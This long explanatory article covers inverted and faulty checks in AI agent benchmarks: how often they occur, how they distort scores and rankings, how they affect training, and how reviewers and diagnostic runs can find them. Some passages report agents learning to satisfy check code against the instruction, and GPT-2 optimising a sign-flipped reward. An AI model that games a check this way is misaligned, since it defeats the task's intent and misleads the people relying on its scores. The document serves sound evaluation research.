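Vaghasiya and colleagues counted every kind of wrong verdict. They ran one model on each of four tool-use benchmarks, and three experts reviewed the full records of 496 runs. The experts disagreed with the benchmark's verdict on 92 runs (18.5%).

| Benchmark | Runs reviewed | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench (retail) | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
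| BFCL v4 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

The experts reviewed passes as well as failures, so this rate avoids the bias of a study that reviews only failures. But the researchers chose the four benchmarks as representative examples and don't describe sampling tasks at random, so the 18.5% applies only to these runs, not to tool-use benchmarks in general.

It is also weak evidence about inversion, because one run per task can't show that a check both fails good work and passes bad work. In tau2-bench, 8 of the 11 errors were good runs that failed and 3 were bad runs that passed, but on different tasks. Some errors may not recur if the same task is run and marked again. In LiveMCPBench, a language model writes new marking criteria and applies them each time, and 23 complete runs of the same set-up scored between 57.9% and 76.8%. Part of that spread comes from the agent,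 but a judge that varies this much will sometimes give the wrong verdict by chance.

Other audits have focused on tasks that were likely to be faulty. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) discusses OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks. OpenAI had selected those tasks because its model o3 did not solve them consistently, so the rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But the audit found about 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. The faults described are mostly tests that are too strict, for example because they import a helper function that the issue never names.

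Researchers also count different things. Song and colleagues verified 40 robot checks that accept failed work, but none of their five categories of cause covers a check that contradicts its task. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted bugs instead of tasks. They followed up suspicious scores and found 22 bugs in seven robot benchmarks. One is the LIBERO-PRO loading error described earlier, which counts as a single bug although it affects whole groups of tasks. In its starkest case, the robot is told to "turn on the stove" but the check requires the stove to be off.

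These studies can't give a general rate of inversion because one counts failed runs, another tasks, another verdicts and another bugs. A few per cent or less seems a reasonable guess for benchmarks that people have reviewed task by task, but not for a set of tasks that a program has just rewritten.

### The effect on a score

Suppose that a share p of a benchmark's tasks has checks that swap pass and fail completely, and that a model truly succeeds at rate s on every kind of task. It passes the sound tasks at rate s and the inverted ones at rate 1 − s, so its observed score is

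(1 − p)s + p(1 − s) = s + p(1 − 2s).

If 5% of tasks are inverted (p = 5%), a model with a true score of 90% gets 86%, and one with a true score of 60% gets 59%. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 27. In general, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2p, because the better model trails on inverted tasks by as much as it leads on the others.

If 5% of tasks instead fail every run, each model gets 95% of its true score, so the two models get 85.5% and 57%. These scores are lower than with inverted tasks, but the gap shrinks only to 28.5 points because it is multiplied by 1 − p.

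Real inverted checks usually fall between these cases. The inverted backup check, for example, fails every good run but passes only half of the bad ones. For any faulty check with the same J on all affected tasks, the gap shrinks by the factor

1 − p(1 − J).

The result is 1 − 2p for a complete swap (J = −1), 1 − p for a check that always fails (J = 0), and 1 − 1.5p for the backup check (J = −0.5). How much an inverted check distorts a comparison therefore depends on how often agents make the particular mistake it rewards.

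The damage grows as models improve. The table assumes that 5% of tasks have completely swapped checks. Its last column shows how many of the model's recorded failures are really successes.

| True score | Observed score | Change in points | Recorded failures that are really successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | +3 | 1% |
| 60% | 59% | −1 | 7% |
| 90% | 86% | −4 | 32% |
| 98% | 93.2% | −4.8 | 72% |
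| 100% | 95% | −5 | 100% |

Inverted tasks raise the score of a model that would correctly solve fewer than half of them and lower the score of one that would solve more. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are inverted, a perfect model scores 95%, and anyone who studies its failures to find out what it can't do will be studying only faulty tasks.

Inverted checks also distort comparisons between strong models. Suppose one model fails 1% of tasks and another fails 3%. With 5% of checks inverted, their observed failure rates are 5.9% and 7.7%. The gap shrinks only from 2 points to 1.8, but the second model now appears to fail about 1.3 times as often as the first, instead of three times. A small rate of inversion may not matter much on a benchmark where the best model scores 40%, but if scores have risen enough a year later, the same tasks can cause most of the best model's recorded failures.

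### When rankings reverse

In the formula, the better model stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the tasks are inverted, because the formula assumes that each model does equally well on sound and inverted tasks. A ranking can reverse with far fewer inverted tasks if they all penalise the same habit.

Suppose that 95% of tasks are sound, and that model A succeeds on 80% of them and model B on 78%. In the other 5%, the instruction is to reach a target score and stop, but the check passes only runs that exceed the target. Model A follows this instruction 90% of the time, and model B 10%.

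| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 80.5% | 74.6% |
| Observed score | 76.5% | 78.6% |

Model A's true lead of about 6 points becomes a deficit of about 2. With p = 5%, the ranking reverses whenever A's lead on the inverted tasks is more than 19 times its lead on the sound ones, since (1 − p)/p = 19. Here, A leads by 80 points on the inverted tasks and 2 points on the sound ones, a ratio of 40. Reversals should therefore be rare between models of very different ability, and most likely between close competitors with different habits. Tasks like the METR ones that failed agents for stopping at the stated target could cause a reversal.

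The moka pot task may show the same effect within a single task. Chu and colleagues also tested other models on the group of tasks it seems to belong to, where Sonnet 5 had a success rate of 24% and the others had between 62.5% and 75%. But in what appears to be the moka pot variant, Sonnet 5 passed three of its ten runs, while Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at medium effort passed none. Sonnet 5 probably passed by moving the wrong pot, although three runs are little evidence. The effect on the overall results was small. Counting Opus 5's nine moka pot failures as successes would raise its LIBERO-PRO score from 87.0% to 88.1%.

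A check that is merely too strict can also favour a habit. In one task that Chen and colleagues examined, a robot has to place a shoe on a mat. The instruction doesn't say which way the toe should point, but the check accepts only one direction. An accelerated version of the robot's control model usually pointed the toe that way, as in the training demonstrations, and scored 68% against the original model's 65%. When the researchers changed the check to accept both directions, the original model led by 74% to 69%. These margins are small, so the order could partly be luck, but the change raised the original model's score by nine points and the accelerated model's by only one.

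### Measured effects of repairs

Published before-and-after scores often combine several repairs, few of which fix inverted checks. The best-known example is CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed errors in the benchmark and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, the software through which it uses tools. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the benchmark's maintainers, separates the effects of these two changes. The table compares these figures with those for repairs of two inversions described earlier.

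| Benchmark and model | What changed | Before | After | Was it an inversion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 | New scaffold | 42% | 78% | No |
| CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 | Eight tasks regraded, one removed | 78% | 95% | No |
| RuleArena Tax, Gemma 4 31B | Missing "enter zero" step restored | 65% | 73% | Yes, in some cases |
| LIBERO-PRO, changed spatial tasks, π0.5 | Bug fixes, including the loading error | 0.4% | 53.2% | Yes, where the new task rules out the old |

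Of the 53-point rise on CORE-Bench, 36 points came from the scaffold. The other 17 came from addressing checks that were too strict and one impossible task, whose code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. To allow for random variation, the maintainers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range calculated from the three results. When all three results were identical, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a failure. In Anthropic's example, the expected answer was 96.124991…, so 96.12 was marked wrong.

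The split also depends on the order of the changes. The maintainers measured the effect of regrading with the new scaffold already in place, and that scaffold completed more tasks and so exposed more grading errors. They note that when they created the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20% and these errors were much less apparent. A check that rejects good answers lowers a model's score only if the model produces good answers. The maintainers also regraded Opus 4.5's answers by hand, so its 95% isn't directly comparable with other models' automatic scores.

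LIBERO-PRO shows how much an inversion can change scores. In tests by Chen and colleagues, π0.5 rose from 0% to 10.6% on the changed object tasks. Chu and colleagues' table of previously published results lists the same model at 1% on these tasks, so the loading error probably explains much of the apparent failure in published results.

Chen and colleagues also report that the original model moved from last place to first on the spatial tasks, compared with three accelerated versions. Before the fixes, all four versions scored 0.4% or 0.6%, a difference of one run in 500, and afterwards they scored between 52.2% and 53.2%. Both rankings could easily be chance, so the important change is the large rise in all four scores.

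### Inverted checks in training

Developers also use checks to train models. The model attempts a task many times, the check marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the ones that passed more likely. An inverted check therefore misrepresents what the model can do and also trains it to do the opposite of what the task asks.

A simplified version of the model in Rad and colleagues shows why. Let q be the share of the model's answers that are right. Right answers pass at rate 1 − a and wrong ones at rate b, so the average pass rate is q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b. Right answers beat this average by

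(1 − a) − q(1 − a) − (1 − q)b = (1 − q)J.

If training makes each kind of answer grow in proportion to its advantage over the average, q changes at the rate J × q(1 − q). Right answers take over if J is positive and wrong answers if it is negative, while the size of J affects only the speed.

A very unreliable check can therefore still teach the right behaviour. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model with verdicts that were wrong at random at set rates, and recorded its best average result on unit tests, which are small automatic tests of a program. The result was 0.892 when the verdicts failed 5% of good answers and passed 5% of bad ones, 0.869 when both rates were 30%, and 0.781, the lowest, when both were 50% and the verdicts carried no information. Most settings had only one training run, so small differences between them mean little. No setting had a J below 0.

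Checks that are too lenient also leave J positive. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained three families of models with real test suites that accepted some wrong programs. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow in any family and declined in one. A benchmark with a few inverted tasks differs because J is negative on those tasks every time the model attempts them. A model that can recognise them from their wording could learn to do the opposite of the goal on those tasks and still improve on the rest.

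An accident at OpenAI in 2019 shows what happens when the whole reward is reversed. Researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of text in ways that people preferred. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the model's size as 774 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Its reward had two parts:

R = r − βK.

Here, r is a score learned from people's ratings, K measures how far the model has drifted from its original way of writing, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift. The penalty keeps the text natural.

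*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a code change that reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to get the lowest possible ratings. That reversal alone would also have rewarded the model for drifting from the original language model, and it would probably have produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out and drift was still penalized. The model therefore kept writing fluent English. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only when it had finished. They suggest that letting any rater halt training could have prevented this.

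The GPT-2 bug reversed a learned reward, but recent agents can also learn directly from a benchmark's checks. Huang and colleagues let one model control a robot while a second model wrote a library of skills and advice for it. The second model could read the check's code in one version of the experiment and saw only whether each run had passed in the other. On 16 tasks where the check and the instruction disagreed, the robot passed 51.6% of test runs with the library written with access to the code and 27.8% with the other library. When the researchers judged the same runs with checks rewritten to follow the instructions, the pass rates were 45.0% and 47.2%.

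Most of these checks were too strict rather than inverted, so the experiment doesn't measure how well an agent learns reversed behaviour, but it does show that an agent learns whatever the check requires. In a further test on ten of the tasks, the second model read the rewritten checks instead. With the resulting library, the robot passed 65.0% of runs under those checks and 13.5% under the originals. The skills that came from reading the original checks also helped little on ten new tasks. The robot passed 71 of 200 runs with a library from the model that had read the checks, 80 with one from the model that had seen only passes and failures, and 65 with no library.

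## How do human reviewers find these tasks, and what do they miss?

Developers often ask people to read a benchmark's tasks before releasing it. A reviewer can compare the author's goal, the instruction and the check, but many reviews compare only two of these, so they can find only some inversions. Three reviews from 2026 show how much reviewers' findings depend on what they see and in what order.

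### Comparing a rewritten task with the original

*No More, No Less* describes TAB, a benchmark of 89 tasks rewritten from Terminal-Bench. TAB tests whether agents use relevant information they come across and ignore irrelevant requests. The researchers removed necessary details from each instruction, such as the port number for a web server, and hid them in a file or command output that the agent would probably read. They also put a distractor there, such as a request to save the system's kernel version to a file. They kept the original checks.

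Four computer scientists then independently reviewed every task on a web page that showed the old and new instructions side by side. They answered five questions with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The first two were whether the new instruction kept the original goal and removed only specific details, and whether the hidden information accurately restored those details. The other three were about whether different versions of the distractor were as closely related to the task as the researchers intended.

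A single "no" or "unsure" failed the task and required a written comment. The first author revised the failed tasks and sent them back to the reviewers who had objected, until everyone was satisfied. Only 29 tasks passed all four reviewers on the first attempt, and the other 60 needed revision. The second question received the most objections, with 32 answers of "no" and 38 of "unsure".

The reviewers often objected to different tasks. Of the 60 that needed revision, only three drew objections from all four reviewers, and 25 drew an objection from just one. A majority vote would have let those 25 through unchanged. One reviewer chosen at random and working alone would have failed between 25 and 33 of the 60 on average, or about half.

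Reviewers answering TAB's first question would catch a rewrite that reversed the goal, but none of the five questions covers the check. If a Terminal-Bench task already had an inverted check, the old and new instructions could still match, and all four reviewers could pass the task. The researchers also ran the original reference solutions, but that confirms only that each check accepts one particular outcome.

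### Writing down the intent first

*TerminalWorld*, which generates tasks from recordings of people at a command line, used a different order. Three of its authors reviewed a random sample of 150 tasks from the full set of 1,530. For each task, the reviewer first read only the recording's transcript, title and description, and wrote a sentence about what the person had been trying to do. The reviewer then opened the generated instruction, reference solution and check, and rated the task as faithful, drifted or unrelated.

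By majority vote, 136 tasks (90.7%) were faithful and 14 had drifted. Some of the 14 dropped the recording's main goal and kept only a secondary step. Others replaced the real work with a mock-up, so an agent could pass without doing what the person in the recording had done.

This method can catch the misread recording described earlier, where the instruction, the check and the solution all had the agent keep the oldest backup. A reviewer who had already written "keep the newest backup" would notice the reversal, but someone who saw only the finished task would find no inconsistency between its parts.

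*TerminalWorld* doesn't list reversal among the main kinds of drift. But even if none of the 150 sampled tasks was reversed, as much as 2% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks, could be. At that rate, a random sample of 150 would contain no reversed tasks about 5% of the time (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### What agreement between reviewers can show

*TerminalWorld* also reports how far its reviewers agreed, using a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

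κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is how often two reviewers of the same task give it the same rating, averaged over all tasks and pairs of reviewers. Pₑ is how often they would agree if everyone rated at random in the proportions the group actually used. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Reviewer | Faithful | Drifted | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 | 11 | 0 |
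| 2 | 135 | 14 | 1 |
| 3 | 133 | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 407 | 40 | 3 |

Of the 450 ratings, 90.4% are "faithful", 8.9% "drifted" and 0.7% "unrelated". Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of these shares:

Pₑ = 0.904² + 0.089² + 0.007² ≈ 0.826.

The reported kappa of 0.67 therefore implies that P is about 0.943, which fits the 93% to 95% agreement that *TerminalWorld* reports for individual pairs of reviewers. Agreement could exceed chance by at most 17.4 percentage points, and it exceeded chance by 11.7, or 67% of that maximum.

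*TerminalWorld* calls this substantial agreement, but kappa doesn't measure accuracy. If all three reviewers misunderstand a recording in the same way, their ratings match and kappa goes up.

Kappa also depends on how common faults are. With the same 94% agreement but equal numbers of faithful and drifted ratings, Pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa about 0.88. Comparing the kappas of two benchmarks with very different shares of faulty tasks is therefore misleading.

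For rare faults like inversion, kappa can be almost useless. Suppose that two people review 100 tasks, two of which have inverted checks, and each person finds a different one. They agree on 98 tasks, so P is 0.98, but Pₑ is 0.9802, which makes kappa slightly negative even though together they found both inversions. If they had both missed both tasks, kappa would be undefined (0/0), and they could truthfully report 100% agreement.

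### Reviewing tasks that a program has flagged

In a third approach, a program chooses which tasks people review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter read each task's instruction, its tests and some models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these 286 in two ways.

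In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often clarifies unclear instructions. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other review, five experienced software engineers judged each task after OpenAI trained them on the benchmark's goals and the types of fault to look for. Each engineer formed an opinion from the instruction, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the automated analysis, then assigned a label and a severity. Disagreements and uncertain cases went to further review.

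The engineers marked 249 tasks as broken (34.1% of the benchmark), and the agent review marked 200 (27.4%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. The largest difference was over tests that are too lenient. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The engineers also tended to find several faults in the same task.

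The audit shows more about what the engineers could confirm than about what they could find themselves. They didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the 249 can't include any fault that the filter missed. They marked 87% of the flagged tasks as broken, but the audit didn't mix in sound tasks at random, which would have shown how often they called a sound task broken.

One of OpenAI's four categories of fault is a misleading prompt, an instruction that points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. In one example, the agent has to turn table-of-contents entries into lines of text. The instruction requires exact spacing and its examples begin with one space, but the tests require two. The check is inverted on this point, because an agent that copies the examples fails and one that ignores them and writes two spaces passes.

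A person could easily miss the difference between the two versions, because web pages normally display several spaces in a row as one. OpenAI's write-up labels each space, presumably for this reason.

Dan and colleagues, who reviewed the same benchmark for SWE-Bench Pro V2, counted 15 tasks (2%) whose main fault was a contradiction between the instruction and the tests. In one, according to the instruction, a function will receive one type of object, but the test passes it another. They counted each task only once, under the fault that their main correction addressed, so the 15 exclude tasks that had a contradiction but also a more prominent fault.

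### Why the order of reading matters

OpenAI's engineers had to reach their own view before seeing the automated analysis, so they could not copy it. But they could see the tests and the reference solution from the start. A reviewer who already knows what will pass the tests may read the instruction as asking for exactly that.

The WebArena task about emailing a shop owner shows how this could happen. It asks agents to draft the email, and they fail if they send it. A reviewer who reads the check first will probably take "draft" to mean "write but don't send" and see nothing wrong. One who reads only the instruction may imagine a customer waiting for a coupon, and write that the shop owner should receive the request. The second reviewer may be wrong, but only that reviewer will notice that the goal is in dispute.

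The same problem affects omissions. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, which uses a language model to write lists of marking criteria, points out that reviewing existing criteria can't reveal what a list leaves out. Experts would have to work out the requirements independently and then compare them with the list. The argument also applies to the conditions in a check. A reviewer can go through the inverted backup check line by line and confirm that each line runs and does something definite with the files, without asking why no line requires Thursday's file to be present.

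It seems best for reviewers to start by reading any source the task was based on and writing down what a good outcome would look like. They can then read the instruction, the check, and finally the reference solution, which comes last because seeing one worked answer can make a strange check look natural. If the instruction is the only statement of the goal, reviewers can still describe a good outcome before opening the check. This can reveal a disagreement between the instruction and the check, but not a case where both misrepresent what the author wanted.

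None of the three reviews compared different reading orders, so the size of the benefit is unknown. But reviewers who read the instruction alone, without the surrounding code, may report it as unclear when any agent could resolve the question by opening a nearby file. They should be free to revise their first answer, provided they keep a record of it.

### Questions that target a reversed check

Reviewers are more likely to find an inversion if they are asked to look for one. They can easily give a quick "yes" to general questions, such as whether a task is clear or its tests are fair. TAB's form made this even easier, because reviewers had to write a comment only if they objected. A question about a concrete outcome takes some effort to answer, whatever the answer is. The table applies five such questions to the backup task, whose instruction is "Delete the old backups, keep the newest."

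| Question | Answer for the inverted backup check |
|---|---|
| Before opening the check: what should the folder contain at the end? | Thursday's file and none of the older three |
| Describe an outcome that passes and would anger the user. | An empty folder |
| Describe an outcome that would please the user and fails. | Thursday's file alone |
| What verdict does an agent get if it does nothing? | Fail |
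| Which line of the check corresponds to "keep the newest"? | The line that requires Thursday's file to be gone |

Reviewers use the second question to find bad outcomes that pass the check, and the third to find good outcomes that fail it. If they find only bad outcomes that pass, the check is too lenient, as in TheAgentCompany's budget task. If they find only good outcomes that fail, the check is too strict, like the Astropy test that accepts only one exact error message. If they find both, the check may be inverted.

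A check may also have two separate faults. Suppose a backup check passes runs that leave old files behind and fails runs that add a harmless log. Reviewers could name a bad run that passes and a good run that fails, but the check still scores the right outcome higher in other respects. In an inversion, these two runs differ on the same point. For example, one folder has lost Thursday's file, the other has kept it, and the check passes only the first.

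The fourth question revealed no fault in the backup check, but it would reveal one in WAH-NL's task 8, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. The fifth is useful for instructions with words such as "not", "except", "at least" or "newest", because a single wrong symbol in the check can reverse their meaning. For a numerical limit, reviewers can also ask what happens at exactly the limit. This would have revealed the fault in the METR tasks, which told agents to reach a score and failed them for stopping there.

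These questions follow from the definition of an inverted check and from known cases. Whether they help reviewers find more inversions is untested.

### Faults that passed a careful screening

SWE-bench Verified is a good case for studying how much human review can miss, because OpenAI screened it unusually carefully. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then independently rated each task from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe) on whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions.

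OpenAI kept the worst of the three ratings, so one developer could remove a task by giving it a 2 or a 3. Developers could also report other serious problems in a free-text comment. This process removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI acknowledged that it probably discarded many sound ones. OpenAI then chose 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many of the hardest as possible.

The research group Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of these 500 tasks were flawed. It pointed out that the projects' own maintainers had accepted every code change and that three people had reviewed every task. But maintainers judge whether a change is good for their project, not whether a stranger who has read only the issue could pass the change's tests.

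OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, the audit mentioned earlier. It covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found material faults in 59.4% of them. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
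|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The 59.4% applies only to this selected, difficult subset. But even the minimum it implies for the whole benchmark, 16%, is well above Epoch AI's estimate.

Reviewers in the first screening had to judge whether the tests would reject valid solutions, which was the right question for catching most of these faults. To answer it, a developer has to imagine solutions other than the one in front of them, which is hard when the tests look reasonable and the reference solution passes. By the second review, OpenAI knew from o3's failures where to look. The second review also had twice as many people per task, and they may have used a stricter standard, so the difference between the two reviews doesn't only reflect what the first group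 missed.

Neither review included a direct question about inversion. In 2024, both main questions concerned good work that fails, and the free comment was the only place where developers could report bad work that passes. An inverted test, if anyone noticed it, would therefore have looked like one that was too strict. The 2026 categories have the same limitation. A fully inverted test would make a capable model fail most of the time, so it would probably be among the 138. It could be one of the seven other faults, but the engineers could equally have recorded it as a demand for a particular implementation.

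A model's success does not prove that a task can be solved from its description either, because the model may have memorized the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software project, had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

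### Shared assumptions and tired reviewers

Adding reviewers helps most when their mistakes are independent. If three people each have an independent 30% chance of missing a fault, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But if one fault in ten looks correct to everyone who reads it, no number of similar reviewers will find more than 90% of the faults.

A benchmark's reviewers often have a lot in common. In TAB and *TerminalWorld*, the reviewers were also authors of the benchmark, so they knew what the tasks were supposed to measure. This may have helped them see when a task failed to measure it, but it also made it easier for them to fill gaps in an instruction without noticing. OpenAI's five engineers came from outside the project, but all had learned the same list of fault types. One remedy is to include a reviewer who knows the subject but not the benchmark, and to show that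 person only the instruction.

Fatigue probably matters too, although these reviews don't show how much. Each TAB reviewer had to answer 445 questions. In the 2024 screening of SWE-bench, 93 developers made about 5,100 reviews, or 55 each on average. If 2% of tasks have inverted checks, a typical developer would see about one, after dozens of tasks with other faults or none.

Review organisers can measure how well reviewers spot reversed checks by planting tasks with deliberately reversed checks and counting how many the reviewers find. OpenAI's entry test in 2024 partly did this, but developers took it before starting the work. It could show that a developer was able to recognise faults, but not that they were still finding them fifty tasks later.

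More time per task may also help. Dan and colleagues report that 23 engineers, each working in a programming language they used professionally, spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task. They had to label each reported fault as real, partly real or mistaken, and cite the file and line that supported their answer. They rejected the reports on 45 tasks. Requiring evidence makes it harder to approve a report without checking it, but the engineers still started from faults that someone else had suggested.

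### Reading a check without running it

Some faults are very hard to spot by reading a task's text. Dan and colleagues first had a language model compare each instruction with its tests and reference solution, without running anything, and a person reviewed what it flagged. This flagged 161 tasks. They also ran four combinations of model and software on every task and had a model examine the failures. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the reading stage had missed. Not every flag was a real fault, but the comparison suggests reading and running find largely different problems.

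One task that the runs exposed asks for a program that lists the applications on a Mac and uses the folder's name when an application's name can't be read. Two of the four combinations followed this instruction and reported "Sample.app". The test expects "Sample", because the reference solution removes ".app", a step the instruction doesn't include. Dan and colleagues class this as an unstated requirement. It could also count as a small inversion, because an agent that used the folder's name as instructed failed, while one that altered it would have passed. A reader who compares the instruction with the reference solution could easily overlook such a small step.

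Other faults are outside the task files. In LIBERO-PRO, the program that loaded the instructions caused the inversion, so a reviewer could have read every task file carefully and found nothing wrong.

Reading can also fail when the fault is in plain view. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics*, a language model scored code changes against a list of criteria without running them. It gave 0.943 out of 1 to a change to Astropy that contained a malformed line, although the resulting code could not be loaded. A person concentrating on what a program is meant to do can overlook this sort of mistake too.

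The best protection is for reviewers to do the task themselves. For the 200 tasks in its manually verified subset, *TerminalWorld* had people start each environment, carry out the reference solution step by step, and confirm that the instruction stated everything the check required. This finds broken environments and missing requirements, but the reviewers were following a solution that the check already accepted.

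XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) is a set of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim. Two people independently completed every task from start to finish and examined whether the scoring captured the intended outcome. If someone who has read only the instruction does the work correctly and the check fails it, the fault is hard to miss, even for a person who would have found nothing wrong by reading the check's code.

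The researchers then had several AI agents attempt the tasks, because agents find solutions that people don't think of. The audits looked for faults such as a task that asks for the shortest walking route but has a check that tests only the places along the way, so a driving route also gets credit. Two careful people would probably both choose the walking route and never discover the fault.

Completing tasks by hand is slow. The median task in *OSWORLD 2.0* takes a person about 1.6 hours, so two attempts at each of the 108 tasks would take roughly 350 hours. When a correct attempt fails, the check may be inverted, but it may also be too strict, or the environment may be broken. To tell these apart, someone also has to do the task wrong on purpose and see whether that attempt passes.

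## Which test runs show that a check points the wrong way?

Developers can expose most fully inverted checks with four short runs of each task. Before each run, they write down the verdict it deserves. They then carry out the run in the task's environment and compare the check's verdict with their own. For the backup task, whose instruction is "Delete the old backups, keep the newest", the runs could be:

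- The reference solution deletes Monday's, Tuesday's and Wednesday's files and keeps Thursday's. It should pass.
- The do-nothing run leaves all four files in place. It should fail.
- The partial run deletes only Monday's and Tuesday's files. It should fail. In a task that produces a document, a corrupted file can play the same role.
- The opposite run deletes Thursday's file and keeps the other three. It should fail.

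### Reading the four verdicts together

| Check | Passes a run if | Reference | Do-nothing | Partial | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | the three old files are gone and Thursday's is present | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Inverted | Thursday's file is gone | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Always failing | never | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Too lenient | Thursday's file is present | pass | pass | pass | fail |
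| Too strict | the folder holds Thursday's file and nothing else | pass | fail | fail | fail |

The inverted check and the check that always fails both reject the reference solution, so without the opposite run, developers could easily conclude that the environment is broken or the task is impossible. The opposite run distinguishes the two checks because only the inverted one passes it.

Which runs pass and which fail depends on the fault. In WAH-NL's task with the apple and the wine, the reference solution fails and the do-nothing run passes. The do-nothing run is also the opposite run in this task, because the objects start where the check wrongly requires them to be.

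The four runs can't distinguish the strict check from the sound one. We need a fifth run that reaches a good outcome in a different way, such as deleting the three old files and leaving a log. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well language models write checks, likewise requires test cases that expose a check that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution. It also reruns each case from the same starting state and requires the same verdict, which is sensible wherever a language model acts as the judge.

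### Tasks where the right response is to change nothing

Suppose an airline customer asks to move a flight, but the ticket doesn't allow changes. In the reference solution, the agent looks up the rule, explains it and leaves the booking alone. In the opposite run, it moves the flight. In the partial run, it explains the rule and keeps the flight but still charges the change fee. In the do-nothing run, it sends an empty reply, so the database ends up the same as in the reference solution.

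| Check | Passes a run if | Reference | Do-nothing | Partial | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, if only the booking matters | the database is unchanged | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Sound, if the customer also needs an answer | the database is unchanged and the reply explains the rule | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Inverted | the flight has moved | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Always failing | never | fail | fail | fail | fail |
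| Too lenient | the flight has not moved | pass | pass | pass | fail |

On the backup task, a do-nothing run that passes is a warning sign. Here, if only the booking matters, a do-nothing run should pass, so the warning sign is a failure. A script that required every do-nothing run to fail would flag the sound check in the top row and miss the inverted one. It would also raise many false alarms, for example on the tau-bench requests that an empty agent passes. *Veritas* (2026) counts 24 airline tasks whose reference solution changes nothing in the database, and a do-nothing run gets full marks on 23 of them.

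Developers must also decide whether an empty reply counts as success. *VerifierBench* doesn't allow two cases to have opposite expected verdicts if they give the check identical information. A reasoned refusal and an empty reply leave the database in the same state, so a check that inspects only the database can't pass one and fail the other. If the customer needs an answer, the check has to inspect the reply too.

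Another solution is to combine the prohibition with a required action. *CoworkerBench* places an agent in a simulated organisation for a working day, and 28.6% of its 566 checks concern things the agent must not do. In one task, the agent is a television programming director, and a network broadcast has displaced a show that an advertiser was counting on. The agent must not offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. The same check requires the agent to write to the advertiser about that night's show by 6:30 p.m., so an agent that stays silent fails.

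### When the reference solution shares the mistake

Suppose whoever wrote the inverted backup check misread the instruction and wrote the reference solution from the same misreading. The solution deletes Thursday's file, and the check passes it. The do-nothing and partial runs fail, as they should. If the same person then creates the opposite run by reversing the solution, that run deletes the three old files, keeps Thursday's, and fails. The verdicts are pass, fail, fail and fail, the same as for a sound check, although only the last run did what the instruction asked.

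To avoid this, developers should derive the runs and their expected verdicts from the instruction alone. If the instruction is "Keep the newest", any run that deletes Thursday's file is bad, regardless of what the stored solution does. If the check passes such a run, the check is inverted.

The risk is greatest when a program generates the reference answers and developers then use the same program to test the check. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), an account of reviving old software with coding agents, describes this as an oracle grading itself. The program's output always matches the reference answers, so a semantic error can survive indefinitely. In one case, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which contained a scale factor that the specification had never defined.

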